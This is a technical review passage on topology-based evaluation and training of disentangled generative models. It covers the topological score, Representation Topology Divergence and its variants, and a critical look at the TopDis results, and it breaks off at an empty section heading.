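Zhou and colleagues tested VAEs and GANs on dSprites, CelebA and CelebA-HQ, a version of CelebA with higher image quality. GANs usually have no encoder, so MIG and the FactorVAE score cannot evaluate them directly, while the topological score only needs images from the generator. The average scores on dSprites over five runs were:

| Model | Topological score on dSprites |
|---|---|
| β-VAE, Burgess's version | 23.53 |
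| β-TCVAE | 14.92 |
| FactorVAE | 8.66 |
| VAE | 7.05 |
| β-VAE | 6.53 |

Burgess's version works the same way as AnnealedVAE. Its score varied considerably, with a reported spread of ±8.14. On CelebA, the ordinary β-VAE came first, with 15.10 ± 8.94.

Parts of this ranking are puzzling. The β-VAE, which was designed to improve disentanglement, scored below the plain VAE on dSprites but came first on CelebA. FactorVAE also scored much lower than β-TCVAE, although both penalise total correlation.

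Chance could explain some of the differences in score. The last three models lie within 2.1 points of one another, and if their scores varied even half as much as those of Burgess's version, five runs would be too few to rank them. The top model's lead is more convincing, though it is only about as large as the spread of that model's own scores.

### Does the score agree with the others?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their score ranks models much as existing scores do. They compare it with MIG, the FactorVAE score and perceptual path length, which measures how abruptly generated images change as the code varies. They do not report a rank correlation, the usual measure of how closely two rankings agree.

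With only five models, a similar ranking is weak evidence. There are 120 ways to rank them, and 21 of these have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with any given ranking, so two unrelated scores would reach that level about 17% of the time. The reference scores also differ from one another, so no new score can match all of them closely. Locatello and colleagues add that even a clear positive correlation does not show that two scores measure the same property.

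Another score that works without labels has had a more informative test. In *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors*, Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger (2022) hypothesise that settings which favour disentanglement make training follow a similar course whatever the random start. They train several networks with the same settings, record how each decoder responds to a fixed set of images during training, and measure how much the networks differ. Smaller differences give a better rank.

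They trained VAEs on dSprites with β from 1 to 16 and between 2 and 32 latents, then compared their ranking with those of three labelled scores:

| Labelled score | Rank correlation, 5 starts per setting | Rank correlation, 25 starts per setting |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE score | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.02 |
| FactorVAE score | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.60 ± 0.04 |
| MIG | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.69 ± 0.02 |

The agreement is moderate and, with five starts, quite uncertain. Holtz and colleagues mention the topological score but do not test it, so these figures are no evidence for or against it. They do show that the claim of similar rankings would need many settings, enough random starts, and a numerical measure of agreement. The ranking compares settings rather than individual networks, so it does not help a user pick the best of several runs with the same settings.

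### What the score can miss

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their score cannot separate factors whose slices have the same topology. This affects even dSprites. In an idealised version with continuous factors, each of the three shapes forms its own piece. Within a piece, both positions and the size vary along open intervals, while the orientation runs around a loop. The slices then have these shapes:

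| Fixed factor | Pieces | Loops in total |
|---|---|---|
| horizontal position | 3 | 3 |
| vertical position | 3 | 3 |
| size | 3 | 3 |
| orientation | 3 | 0 |
| shape | 1 | 1 |

The five factors produce only three kinds of slice. Even with a perfect code, topology alone would group horizontal position, vertical position and size together. A latent that mixed the two positions might also look the same as a latent that encoded only one of them.

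In practice the score may still tell such factors apart, because relative living times also depend on distances. The corners of a rectangle with sides 1 and 3 form a loop at $t = 3$ that fills at about 3.16. If $t$ runs up to the longest distance, the loop exists for 5% of the range, compared with 29% for the square, although the two outlines are homeomorphic. This sensitivity can help to separate factors, but it also means that the score can show a difference between two slices of a single factor even when their topology is the same.

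They also describe the reliance on homology as a limit, since homology cannot distinguish every pair of different shapes. Counting only one-dimensional holes discards more information. A line, a filled disc and a hollow ball have no such holes, so an ideal calculation would not distinguish them.

The choice of VGG16 also matters. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier measures for often depending on an "ad-hoc external model", but their own distances come from a network trained on photographs. A network is useful here because raw pixel distances are a poor measure of large movements. Two copies of a sprite that do not overlap are equally far apart in raw pixels whether the gap between them is one pixel or 30. Khrulkov and Oseledets computed their score without an extra network, but suggested that features from one might work better for data with very many dimensions.

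Extracting features can change the topology of the data, however. If VGG16 gave nearly the same features to a sprite at every angle, the loop of orientations would shrink almost to a point and its hole would disappear. Training a network to classify objects can encourage this, because an object's label stays the same when it moves or turns. The effect on the ranking is unclear without repeating the comparison with other networks. A network trained on photographs is also not an obvious choice for images of small white shapes on a black background.

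The score is also a poor measure of image quality. Khrulkov and Oseledets note that topology stays the same if every point in a dataset shifts by the same amount, and they recommend combining their measure with others that assess how the images look. Similarly, a decoder could produce slices with a perfectly constant shape even if the sprites it drew were unrecognisable.

In *A Short Round-Up of Topology-Based Papers at ICLR 2021*, Rieck found the work of Zhou and colleagues a compelling case for topological features. He also pointed out that they only observe models after training, and called for methods that use topology to enforce disentanglement. TopDis is one such method. Its training loss uses Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) to compare decoded images before and after a shift in a latent variable.

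## How does a topological loss train a model to separate factors?

TopDis trains a VAE with an extra penalty. Each training step shifts one latent for a whole batch of images, and the penalty is high if the shift changes how the images connect into pieces and loops. Balabin and colleagues reason that moving along one true factor is continuous and reversible (a homeomorphism), so it should preserve these features. Training with this penalty requires a measure of topological change whose gradients can be computed.

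### Representation Topology Divergence

The measure is RTD, which Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2022 to compare two neural networks' representations of the same data. It takes two point clouds whose points are matched in pairs. In TopDis, each pair is a decoded image before and after the shift. RTD uses only the distances within each cloud, so the clouds can lie in spaces of different dimension.

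Let $w_{ij}$ be the distance between points $i$ and $j$ in cloud $X$, and $w'_{ij}$ the distance between the corresponding points in $X'$. At any scale $t$, each cloud has a graph that joins the points at most $t$ apart. The minimum graph joins a pair if either cloud's graph does, that is, if $\min(w_{ij}, w'_{ij}) \le t$. Two groups of points therefore join in the minimum graph at a scale no larger than in $X$. If the scale is smaller, RTD records the interval between the two scales.

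Write $L(X,X')$ for the total length of these intervals. Swapping the clouds gives $L(X',X)$, which measures the delays in $X'$, and RTD is the average:

$$\mathrm{RTD}(X,X') = \tfrac12\big(L(X,X') + L(X',X)\big).$$

For example, suppose four points $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ lie on a line, at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6 in $X$ and at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 in $X'$.

| Pair | Distance in $X$ | Distance in $X'$ | Minimum |
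|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b–c | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| c–d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a–c | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| b–d | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| a–d | 6 | 3 | 3 |

At $t = 1$ the minimum graph connects all four points, but $X$ still has two pieces, which join at $t = 4$. This gives one interval, [1, 4]. The other direction has no intervals, because the minimum distances are the same as those in $X'$. RTD is therefore (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

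A continuous, invertible map takes $X$ to $X'$. It leaves the line unchanged up to 1, shrinks the interval from 1 to 5 to a quarter of its length, and shifts everything beyond 5 to the left by 3. A purely topological measure would be unaffected by this map, so RTD also depends on distances. The RTD between $X$ and a copy with every distance doubled is 3, even though the clusters are the same.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes the usual remedy, which is to divide each cloud's distances by their 90th percentile before comparing the clouds. A cloud and a copy of it at twice the scale then have an RTD of zero. The example above still has an RTD of about 0.38, because the gap between $b$ and $c$ is relatively larger in $X$ than in $X'$.

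RTD also depends on which points in one cloud are matched to which points in the other. Suppose $X'$ has the same four positions as $X$, but with $b$ and $c$ swapped, so $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ lie at 0, 5, 1 and 6. The two clouds have identical barcodes, but their RTD is 6. At $t = 1$ the minimum graph joins $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $d$, $d$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, which makes a loop that neither cloud has. The formal definition of RTD includes such loops as well as delayed joins. Here the delay and the loop each last from 1 to 4, in both directions.

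*Learning Topology-Preserving Data Representations* (Trofimov, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2023) gives two guarantees. First, if RTD is zero in both directions and in every dimension, the clouds have the same barcodes, with each feature in the same place. Second, no RTD interval can be longer than the largest change in any pairwise distance. In practice, both Trofimov's group and Balabin's compute only the lowest dimension, which covers joins and loops but not enclosed cavities. Computing only this dimension is faster, and Trofimov and colleagues report that the higher ones often contribute almost nothing.

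In practice, two shapes can have a low RTD and still differ. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) tested autoencoders with an RTD loss on data with torsion, a kind of twist in which a loop can be filled only when it is traced more than once. On a double loop, the lowest RTD loss did not guarantee that the reconstruction kept the torsion, and on a triple loop the autoencoder reproduced neither the torsion nor the overall structure.

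### One training step

Zhou and colleagues compared slices, and Barannikov and colleagues had likewise used RTD on slices from a model that was already disentangled. But the images in a training batch differ in every factor, so they never lie on a single slice. Balabin and colleagues therefore shift the whole batch along one latent and compare it with itself:

1. Encode a batch of 64 images and draw a code for each.
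2. Pick one latent at random, and a direction, up or down.
3. Compute the mean and variance of that latent over the batch, and use them to turn each value into a percentile.
4. Add 1/8 to every percentile, or subtract 1/8 if the direction is down. Drop any image whose percentile would leave the range from 0 to 1.
5. Turn the new percentiles back into values of the latent, leaving the other nine latents alone.
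6. Decode the original codes and the shifted codes, which gives two matched clouds of images.
7. Compute RTD between the two clouds and add it to the VAE loss with a weight γ:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} + \gamma\,\mathrm{RTD}\big(\hat X_{\text{original}}, \hat X_{\text{shifted}}\big).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}$ can be the ordinary VAE loss or a modified one, such as the β-VAE or FactorVAE loss. With the FactorVAE loss, the model has one penalty for total correlation and another for topology. None of the steps uses labels.

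Each decoded image is a point with one coordinate for each colour channel of each pixel. For complex images, Balabin and colleagues suggest measuring distances between features from a network instead of pixel values. The loss is the sum of either the interval lengths or their squares. Squaring makes one long interval count for more than several short ones of the same total length.

In their experiments, γ ranged from 1 to 6, and the shift was 1/8 on every dataset. They trained for a million steps and left out the topological loss during the first part to speed up convergence. Trofimov and colleagues also delay the RTD loss in their autoencoder, because RTD takes a long time to compute for an untrained network.

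### A shift that preserves probability

Steps 3 to 5 amount to the formula

$$z' = F^{-1}\big(F(z) + C\big),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative function of a normal distribution, the probability of a value below $z$, and $C$ is 1/8 or −1/8. For a latent with mean 0 and variance 1, an upward shift has these effects:

| $z$ | $F(z)$ | $F(z) + 1/8$ | $z'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.023 | 0.148 | −1.05 |
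| 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.966 | 1.83 |
| 1.2 | 0.885 | 1.010 | dropped |

The shift is small in the middle of the distribution, where values are dense, and larger towards the ends. It drops 8 of the 64 images on average. In an upward shift, the cloud before the shift lacks the top eighth of the latent's values and the cloud after it lacks the bottom eighth.

Balabin and colleagues justify the formula with two propositions. According to Proposition 4.1, two shifts in a row have the same effect as one shift by their sum, as long as no value leaves the range. For example, two shifts of 1/8 move 0 to 0.32 and then to 0.67, and a single shift of 1/4 also moves 0 to 0.67. The shifts also preserve the probability of falling between any two points. A standard normal value has a 34% chance of lying between 0 and 1. A shift of 1/8 moves those points to 0.32 and 1.83, and the chance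 of lying between them is also 34%. According to the same proposition, no other formula has both properties.

Proposition 4.2 extends this from one latent to the whole code and gives the earlier result that the shifts preserve the distribution of codes if and only if the latents are independent. If the latents are independent, moving one of them according to its own distribution leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Conversely, if every shift of the first latent preserves the joint distribution, the second latent must have the same distribution at every value of the first, so the two are independent.

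The algorithm only approximates the conditions of Proposition 4.2, which uses the actual distribution of each latent. In the algorithm, $F$ is a normal distribution with the latent's mean and variance in one batch. The KL term pushes the latents towards normal distributions, but if a latent's values form two clusters, for example, the shift will not preserve their distribution.

### Gradients from a barcode

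Training the networks requires calculating how RTD changes when a pixel in a decoded image changes slightly. This seems difficult with a barcode, which results from a series of yes-or-no events. Trofimov and colleagues solved the problem by tracing each endpoint of an interval to a single distance. An interval opens or closes when a particular edge or triangle enters the graph, and a triangle enters when its longest edge does, so each endpoint equals the length of one edge between two particular points.

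Lengthening the edge that closes an interval lengthens the interval, and lengthening the edge that opens it shortens the interval. If an endpoint comes from the minimum graph, its edge belongs to the cloud where that pair of points is closer together. The gradient of a distance with respect to one of its two points is a unit vector pointing directly away from the other.

The first example has several equal distances, so its gradient is ambiguous. Moving $X'$ to 0, 1.5, 3.5 and 5 avoids this, and leaves the following intervals:

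- In one direction there is the interval [2, 4]. It opens at the distance between $b$ and $c$ in $X'$ and closes at the same pair's distance in $X$.
- In the other direction there are two intervals of [1, 1.5], one for $a$ and $b$ and one for $c$ and $d$. They open at distances in $X$ and close at distances in $X'$.

RTD is again (2 + 0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.5. To reduce it, gradient descent moves $b$ and $c$ closer together in $X$ and further apart in $X'$. If each of these points moves by 0.1, $X$ becomes (0, 1.1, 4.9, 6), $X'$ becomes (0, 1.4, 3.6, 5), and RTD falls to 1.1. In TopDis the points are decoded images, so gradient descent moves them indirectly, by passing the gradient back through the decoder, the codes and the encoder and changing the weights of both networks.

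Only a few pairs of images affect the loss at any one step. With 56 images left after the shift, each cloud has 1,540 pairwise distances, but at most 55 of them join separate pieces of its graph. Some others are involved in loops, and the rest receive no gradient.

As the images change, a different pair may begin to join two pieces. The gradient then changes abruptly, but the loss does not, because the two distances are equal at that moment. Trofimov and colleagues consider this continuity an advantage over TopoAE, an earlier topological autoencoder whose loss can jump in fairly standard situations.

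### Protecting the reconstruction

The topological loss can conflict with the reconstruction error. A change in the weights that makes the two clouds more alike may also make the decoded images less like the originals. Balabin and colleagues deal with this using gradient orthogonalisation, which removes the conflicting part of the topological gradient. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of the topological loss and $g_R$ that of the reconstruction error. If their scalar product $\langle g_T, g_R\rangle$ is negative, so that reducing one loss would raise the other, the training procedure replaces $g_T$ with

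$$g_T^{\perp} = g_T - \frac{\langle g_T, g_R\rangle}{\langle g_R, g_R\rangle}\, g_R.$$

If the product is zero or positive, $g_T$ stays as it is. Suppose the model has two weights, with $g_R = (1, 0)$ and $g_T = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The product is −0.6, so $g_T^{\perp} = (-0.6, 0.8) + 0.6 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.8)$. A small step against $g_T^{\perp}$ leaves the reconstruction error almost unchanged but still reduces the topological loss, at 64% of the rate of a step against $g_T$ with the same learning rate. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, $g_T^{\perp}$ is zero and the topological loss has no effect on that step.

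The formula protects the reconstruction error only approximately, because a step orthogonal to $g_R$ can still change that error by an amount that grows with the square of the step's length. Balabin and colleagues also train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient according to its recent history, so the actual step may not be orthogonal to $g_R$. The formula does not protect the KL term or a penalty on total correlation.

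### The cost of comparing every pair

RTD needs the distance between every pair of images in both clouds. For a batch of $N$ images with $P$ pixel values each and $d$ latents, Balabin and colleagues give the cost as

$$O\big(N^2(P + d)\big).$$

A batch of 64 contains 2,016 pairs and a batch of 128 contains 8,128, so doubling the batch size roughly quadruples the computation needed for the distances. Balabin and colleagues add that calculating the barcode is often quite fast at batch sizes of around 256, and that finding the gradients takes no extra time. RTD can use larger samples when it serves as a measure rather than a loss, because it only has to run once. The default in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* is an average over ten random subsets of 500 points.

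### Later versions of RTD

*RTD-Lite* (2025) introduced a cheaper version that ignores loops and counts only the joins between pieces. It relies on minimum spanning trees. The minimum spanning tree of a cloud is the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all its points, and its edges are the ones at which pieces join as the scale grows. If $T(w)$ is the total length of the tree for distances $w$, then

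$$L_{\text{lite}}(X,X') = T(w) - T\big(\min(w,w')\big).$$

In the first example, the tree for $X$ has edges of 1, 4 and 1, and the tree for the minimum distances has three edges of 1. Their total lengths differ by 6 − 3 = 3, the length of the interval [1, 4].

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, criticise RTD because its two directions can differ greatly and averaging them does not explain why. When they compared 300 points in one cluster with 300 points in two clusters, the directions differed by 13.1. Their symmetric version, SRTD, compares the minimum graph with the maximum graph, which joins a pair only if both clouds' graphs do. SRTD gives the same result in either direction and needs one barcode instead of two. SRTD-lite needs less computation and takes the difference between the trees for the maximum and minimum distances.

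SRTD can also serve as a training loss. Wang and Hu trained autoencoders to compress images of clothing and household objects to 16 numbers each. They report that SRTD and SRTD-lite were among the best losses in the RTD family and faster than the earlier versions. They did not test losses outside this family, and compressing images is a different task from separating factors.

RTD's second defect is that it has no fixed scale. It grows with the number of points and the size of the distances, and a few very long intervals can dominate it. Dividing by the 90th percentile helps, but Wang and Hu consider this a rule of thumb that cannot fully remove the effect of scale. The best weight γ for TopDis may therefore change with the batch size or the type of image.

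Normalised Topological Similarity (NTS) avoids the problem by using only the order of the distances. It takes every pair of points that forms an edge in either cloud's minimum spanning tree, ranks the pairs by distance in each cloud, and computes the correlation between the two rankings, which lies between −1 and 1. This version is called NTS-E. A second version, NTS-M, ranks the same pairs by the scale at which the two points in each pair first belong to the same piece.

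The definitions give the following values for $X$ = (0, 1, 5, 6) and the three versions of $X'$ above, without dividing by a percentile:

| Measure | $X'$ = (0, 1, 2, 3) | $X'$ = (0, 1.5, 3.5, 5) | $X'$ = (0, 5, 1, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| RTD-lite, average of both directions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| SRTD-lite | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| NTS-E | undefined | 1 | −1 |

In the second column, NTS-E is perfect because the gap between $b$ and $c$ is the largest in both clouds, even though its length changes from 4 to 2. In the first column, all three edges of the tree for $X'$ have the same length, so there is no order to compare. NTS is therefore less affected by stretching than RTD, but it cannot replace RTD in the TopDis loss because small changes in the images usually leave the ranks the same, so NTS provides no gradient for training.

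## How much does the topological loss improve disentanglement?

Balabin and colleagues added TopDis to six existing models and compared their scores with and without it. The models were the plain VAE, β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, ControlVAE (which needs a target value for the KL term) and DAVA (an adversarial method that adjusts its own settings during training). All had ten latents and trained for a million steps on dSprites, 3D Shapes, 3D Faces or the version of MPI3D with photographs of complex real objects. The scores were the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and DCI disentanglement.

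### Scores with and without the loss

Excluding the plain VAE, there are 80 comparisons across five models, four datasets and four scores. TopDis raised the score in 70 of them and lowered it in five. The other five were ties on 3D Faces, where every model already had a perfect FactorVAE score. Balabin and colleagues report that the best variant used TopDis in 94% of cases, which seems to include the ties.

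Some of the results, with the reported spread between runs, were as follows:

| Dataset | Base model | MIG without TopDis | MIG with TopDis | DCI without TopDis | DCI with TopDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | β-VAE | 0.272 ± 0.101 | 0.348 ± 0.028 | 0.440 ± 0.102 | 0.506 ± 0.050 |
| dSprites | FactorVAE | 0.295 ± 0.049 | 0.356 ± 0.025 | 0.534 ± 0.029 | 0.521 ± 0.044 |
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE | 0.740 ± 0.141 | 0.839 ± 0.077 | 0.913 ± 0.147 | 0.998 ± 0.004 |
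| 3D Faces | β-VAE | 0.561 ± 0.017 | 0.545 ± 0.005 | 0.873 ± 0.018 | 0.854 ± 0.013 |
| MPI3D | FactorVAE | 0.336 ± 0.056 | 0.377 ± 0.053 | 0.391 ± 0.056 | 0.438 ± 0.065 |
| MPI3D | β-TCVAE | 0.168 ± 0.021 | 0.287 ± 0.011 | 0.233 ± 0.059 | 0.356 ± 0.045 |
| MPI3D | DAVA | 0.234 ± 0.075 | 0.337 ± 0.067 | 0.268 ± 0.051 | 0.401 ± 0.049 |

Averaged over the five base models, MIG rose by about 0.05 on dSprites, 0.09 on 3D Shapes, 0.02 on 3D Faces and 0.09 on MPI3D. The average gains in DCI were almost the same.

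TopDis also helped the plain VAE, which has no other penalty meant to separate factors. Its MIG rose from 0.170 to 0.200 on dSprites, from 0.729 to 0.835 on 3D Shapes, from 0.525 to 0.539 on 3D Faces and from 0.280 to 0.358 on MPI3D, and its DCI rose on all four datasets.

The large gains on MPI3D look less impressive beside the plain VAE's results. Without TopDis, the plain VAE had a higher MIG and DCI there than the β-VAE, β-TCVAE, ControlVAE and DAVA, all of which were designed to improve on it. Adding TopDis to β-TCVAE only raised its MIG to 0.287 and its DCI to 0.356, about the same as the plain VAE's 0.280 and 0.346. A plain VAE is a β-VAE with β = 1, so the β-VAE in the comparison, which used β = 2, was not the strongest available baseline. FactorVAE with TopDis had the best MPI3D scores overall, but only its lead in FactorVAE score over the plain VAE with TopDis (0.665 compared with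 0.595) exceeded its spread between runs.

### How much could be chance?

Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed alone accounts for a large share of the differences between models, so gains need to be compared with the spreads. Of the 40 comparisons that use MIG or DCI, 19 show a gain larger than the bigger of the two spreads, and eight of those are on MPI3D. On that dataset, the improvement in β-TCVAE's MIG is well beyond what chance would explain, but FactorVAE's improvement in MIG, from 0.336 to 0.377, could be due to chance.

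Balabin and colleagues list individual runs only for FactorVAE, with three on each dataset. They used the same random initialisations with and without TopDis, so each run has a natural partner. The changes within these pairs were:

| Dataset | Change in MIG, runs 1 to 3 | Change in DCI, runs 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | −0.010, +0.074, +0.117 | −0.076, +0.045, −0.006 |
| 3D Shapes | +0.132, +0.214, −0.128 | +0.057, +0.219, −0.005 |
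| 3D Faces | +0.034, +0.063, +0.002 | +0.016, −0.005, +0.046 |
| MPI3D | +0.132, +0.028, +0.048 | +0.126, +0.029, +0.007 |

MIG rose in 10 of the 12 pairs and DCI in 8. If TopDis made no difference, and each change were equally likely to be up or down, the chance of at least 10 rises would be about 2%, and of at least 8 about 19%. This is fairly good evidence that TopDis raises MIG for FactorVAE, but only weak evidence that it raises DCI, the score that Carbonneau and colleagues recommend.

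### Choosing the weights

The two versions of FactorVAE differ in their weight on total correlation as well as in whether they use TopDis. Without TopDis, the weight was 20 on dSprites, 30 on 3D Shapes and 10 on MPI3D. With TopDis, it was 5 on every dataset. Part of the difference in scores could therefore come from the lower weight.

A separate test on MPI3D avoids this problem. It kept the weight on total correlation at 5, varied only the weight γ of the topological loss, and stopped after 300,000 steps:

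| γ | MIG | DCI | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 ± 0.020 | 0.357 ± 0.001 | 3888.96 |
| 3 | 0.320 ± 0.003 | 0.401 ± 0.025 | 3891.28 |
| 5 | 0.332 ± 0.033 | 0.397 ± 0.038 | 3892.51 |
| 6 | 0.340 ± 0.035 | 0.412 ± 0.026 | 3892.17 |
| 7 | 0.297 ± 0.042 | 0.362 ± 0.050 | 3892.98 |

At γ = 6, the value used in the main comparison, the gains on MPI3D are about as large as before, so the lower weight on total correlation probably does not explain them. At γ = 7 the gain almost disappears, although the spreads are so wide that the drop may be due to chance. There is no equivalent test for dSprites or 3D Shapes, where the weight on total correlation changed more.

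The best value of γ varied with the model and dataset, and a user with unlabelled images would need a way to find it. According to *Persistence-based topological optimization* (2026), a survey, researchers often choose the weight of a topological penalty by cross-validation, which checks performance on data kept out of training. But without labels it is unclear what to check. Reconstruction error would have been a poor guide in the MPI3D test, because it was lowest with no topological loss. If Balabin and colleagues chose γ by the disentanglement scores, they used labels for tuning. They criticise ControlVAE on similar grounds, because its target for the KL term depends on the number of true factors.

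The topological loss needs no labels, and it fell as MIG rose in a FactorVAE run on MPI3D. This does not show that the loss reliably tracks disentanglement, because both quantities change during training, and a larger γ pushes the loss down whether or not the factors separate. The loss also has no obvious target value. For a β-VAE with TopDis on 3D Shapes, where DCI scores were nearly perfect, it ranged from 0.68 for shifts in object shape to 1.34 for shifts in floor colour.

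A fixed weight might be good enough. Nine of the 16 values of γ listed for β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DAVA are 5, and γ = 5 did nearly as well as γ = 6 in the MPI3D test. However, the main comparison does not include results for a single weight across all models and datasets.

### Reconstruction error

TopDis had no consistent effect on reconstruction error. Across the six base models and four datasets, the error rose in 13 cases and fell in 11. The clearest increase was for the plain VAE on dSprites, where the error rose 10%, from 8.67 to 9.54. On the same dataset, DAVA's error fell from 36.41 to 26.03.

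The errors on MPI3D are all close to 3,880, so percentage changes are not very informative. It is better to compare how much TopDis and other penalties raise the error. FactorVAE's error was 4.6 higher than the plain VAE's, and adding TopDis to FactorVAE raised it by another 1.4.

### Testing the parts of the method

TopDis shifts each value by a fixed share of the latent's distribution. To test how much this choice contributes, Balabin and colleagues ran an ablation that instead added the same amount to every value, set in proportion to the latent's standard deviation in the batch. With this constant shift, FactorVAE had a MIG of 0.342 and a DCI of 0.418 on MPI3D. It kept more than half of the usual gain in DCI but very little of the gain in MIG. The spreads are between 0.04 and 0.07, so the advantage of the usual shift is uncertain.

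The size of the shift mattered less. On dSprites, FactorVAE with TopDis had a MIG of 0.344 for shifts of 1/16, 0.356 for 1/8 and 0.340 for 1/4, compared with 0.295 for FactorVAE alone. DCI was slightly lower than for FactorVAE alone at every size. A shift of 1/8, the value used throughout, also had the highest SAP, 0.082, compared with 0.058 for the other two sizes.

Gradient orthogonalisation, which removes the part of the topological gradient that conflicts with reconstruction, mainly affected reconstruction error. Balabin and colleagues report a lower error throughout training in both of their tests. The disentanglement scores hardly changed for FactorVAE on MPI3D (MIG went from 0.455 to 0.466), and for the plain VAE on dSprites two scores rose and two fell. The MPI3D scores without orthogonalisation are identical on all four measures to those of the first MPI3D run in the list of individual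 runs, so that list may include a run without the technique, even though it is part of the proposed method.

### Correlated factors and the comparison with HFS

TopDis has no explicit penalty for dependence between latents, so it might be expected to cope better than FactorVAE with correlated factors. Balabin and colleagues tested this using code from Roth and colleagues, whose HFS loss encourages every combination of latent values to be possible. In the test, one factor is correlated with all the others. For a pair of factors on a common scale, the correlation takes the form

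$$p(v_1,v_2) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(v_1-v_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

with σ = 0.2 in the experiments of Roth and colleagues. At that setting, a pair of values that differ by 0.4 is only 14% as likely as a pair of equal values.

Adding TopDis to FactorVAE raised DCI from 0.216 to 0.270 on correlated dSprites and from 0.477 to 0.623 on correlated 3D Shapes. MIG rose by less, from 0.086 to 0.103 on dSprites and from 0.363 to 0.403 on 3D Shapes. With independent factors, FactorVAE alone had a DCI of 0.534 on dSprites and 0.848 on 3D Shapes, so TopDis recovered about a sixth of the drop in DCI on dSprites and two fifths on 3D Shapes. These models also kept FactorVAE's total correlation penalty. Testing TopDis on a plain VAE would show more directly how the topological loss performs when factors are correlated, but there is no such test.

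Balabin and colleagues also compared TopDis with HFS on independent factors, using published figures for HFS, and concluded that TopDis always had the higher DCI. Their comparison appears to contain a mistake. It lists the β-VAE with TopDis at 0.556 on dSprites and the β-VAE with HFS at 0.506. But in their main results, 0.506 is the score of the β-VAE with TopDis, and 0.556 that of β-TCVAE with TopDis. Roth and colleagues report 0.499 for the β-VAE with HFS and 0.531 for β-TCVAE with HFS. The four dSprites numbers are all genuine but seem to be in the wrong rows. With the rows corrected, the full comparison of DCI scores is:

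| Dataset | Base model | Without and with HFS | Without and with TopDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | β-VAE | 0.322, 0.499 | 0.440, 0.506 |
| dSprites | β-TCVAE | 0.309, 0.531 | 0.543, 0.556 |
| 3D Shapes | β-VAE | 0.707, 0.912 | 0.913, 0.998 |
| 3D Shapes | β-TCVAE | 0.771, 0.857 | 0.877, 0.901 |
| MPI3D | β-VAE | 0.256, 0.328 | 0.238, 0.337 |
| MPI3D | β-TCVAE | 0.266, 0.328 | 0.233, 0.356 |

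TopDis still has the higher final score in every row, but for the β-VAE on dSprites the lead shrinks from 0.050 to 0.007. HFS produced the larger gain in all four rows for dSprites and 3D Shapes, where its base models started lower, and TopDis did so on MPI3D. The two MPI3D scores for HFS are the same because tuning set the weights of the other penalties to zero, leaving only HFS.

Differences in training could easily account for gaps of this size. The two groups' scores for β-TCVAE on dSprites differ by 0.234 before either loss is added, and Roth and colleagues report medians over at least ten seeds, not means. A fair comparison would have to train the same base models with each loss, using the same tuning budget.

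### Directions in StyleGAN

Balabin and colleagues also applied this idea to a generator that was already trained, without changing its weights. They used StyleGAN, a GAN trained here on photographs of faces. They first used principal component analysis to find the 32 directions in which the codes varied most, because a direction that changes nothing in the image would also have an RTD of zero. Within these directions, they then chose one direction at a time, each at right angles to those already chosen, so that a shift along it gave the lowest RTD. They measured distances between features from the generator's third layer instead of between pixels.

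The search found three directions that looked disentangled: the horizontal angle of the head, the smile and the hair colour. These were judged by eye because the photographs have no factor labels. Balabin and colleagues claim only that the topological loss can be used in this way, not that their search works better than earlier ones.

### Replications and later work

As of October 2026, there is no known independent replication of the TopDis results and no known direct successor to the method. The code is public, so other researchers could repeat the experiments with more seeds.

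In related work, *Disentangled Representation Learning Through Geometry Preservation with the Gromov-Monge Gap* (Uscidda, 2024) proposes a penalty that preserves geometric features such as distances, and tests it on four standard benchmarks. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams, 2026) builds the shape of the factors into the representation, but compares its approach with only one existing disentanglement method, the β-VAE.

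Gupta and colleagues found that a β-VAE trained on dSprites had high average scores, but when they evaluated it on orientation and size alone, only one latent counted as active, so orientation had no latent of its own. The published TopDis scores are also averages over all the factors, so they do not show whether the loss improved every factor a little or a few factors a lot.

Newer kinds of model may have overtaken TopDis. On MPI3D's simple renderings, the flow-matching method of Chi and colleagues reached a FactorVAE score of 0.931 and a DCI of 0.710, while their strongest VAE baseline, DAVA, reached 0.410 and 0.300. DAVA had similar scores in the TopDis experiments on MPI3D's photographs of complex objects (0.404 and 0.268), and TopDis raised them to 0.606 and 0.401. The images and training differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but the gap between the TopDis and flow-matching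 scores is much larger than any gain from TopDis on MPI3D.

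## Why would preserving topology favour the true factors?

Balabin and colleagues argue that moving along a true factor is continuous and reversible, so it preserves the pieces and holes in a set of images. They train models to have a low topological loss, expecting this to separate the factors. But moving along a mixture of factors usually preserves pieces and holes too. If the loss favours the true factors, this is probably because of the distances between images.

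### The argument from continuity

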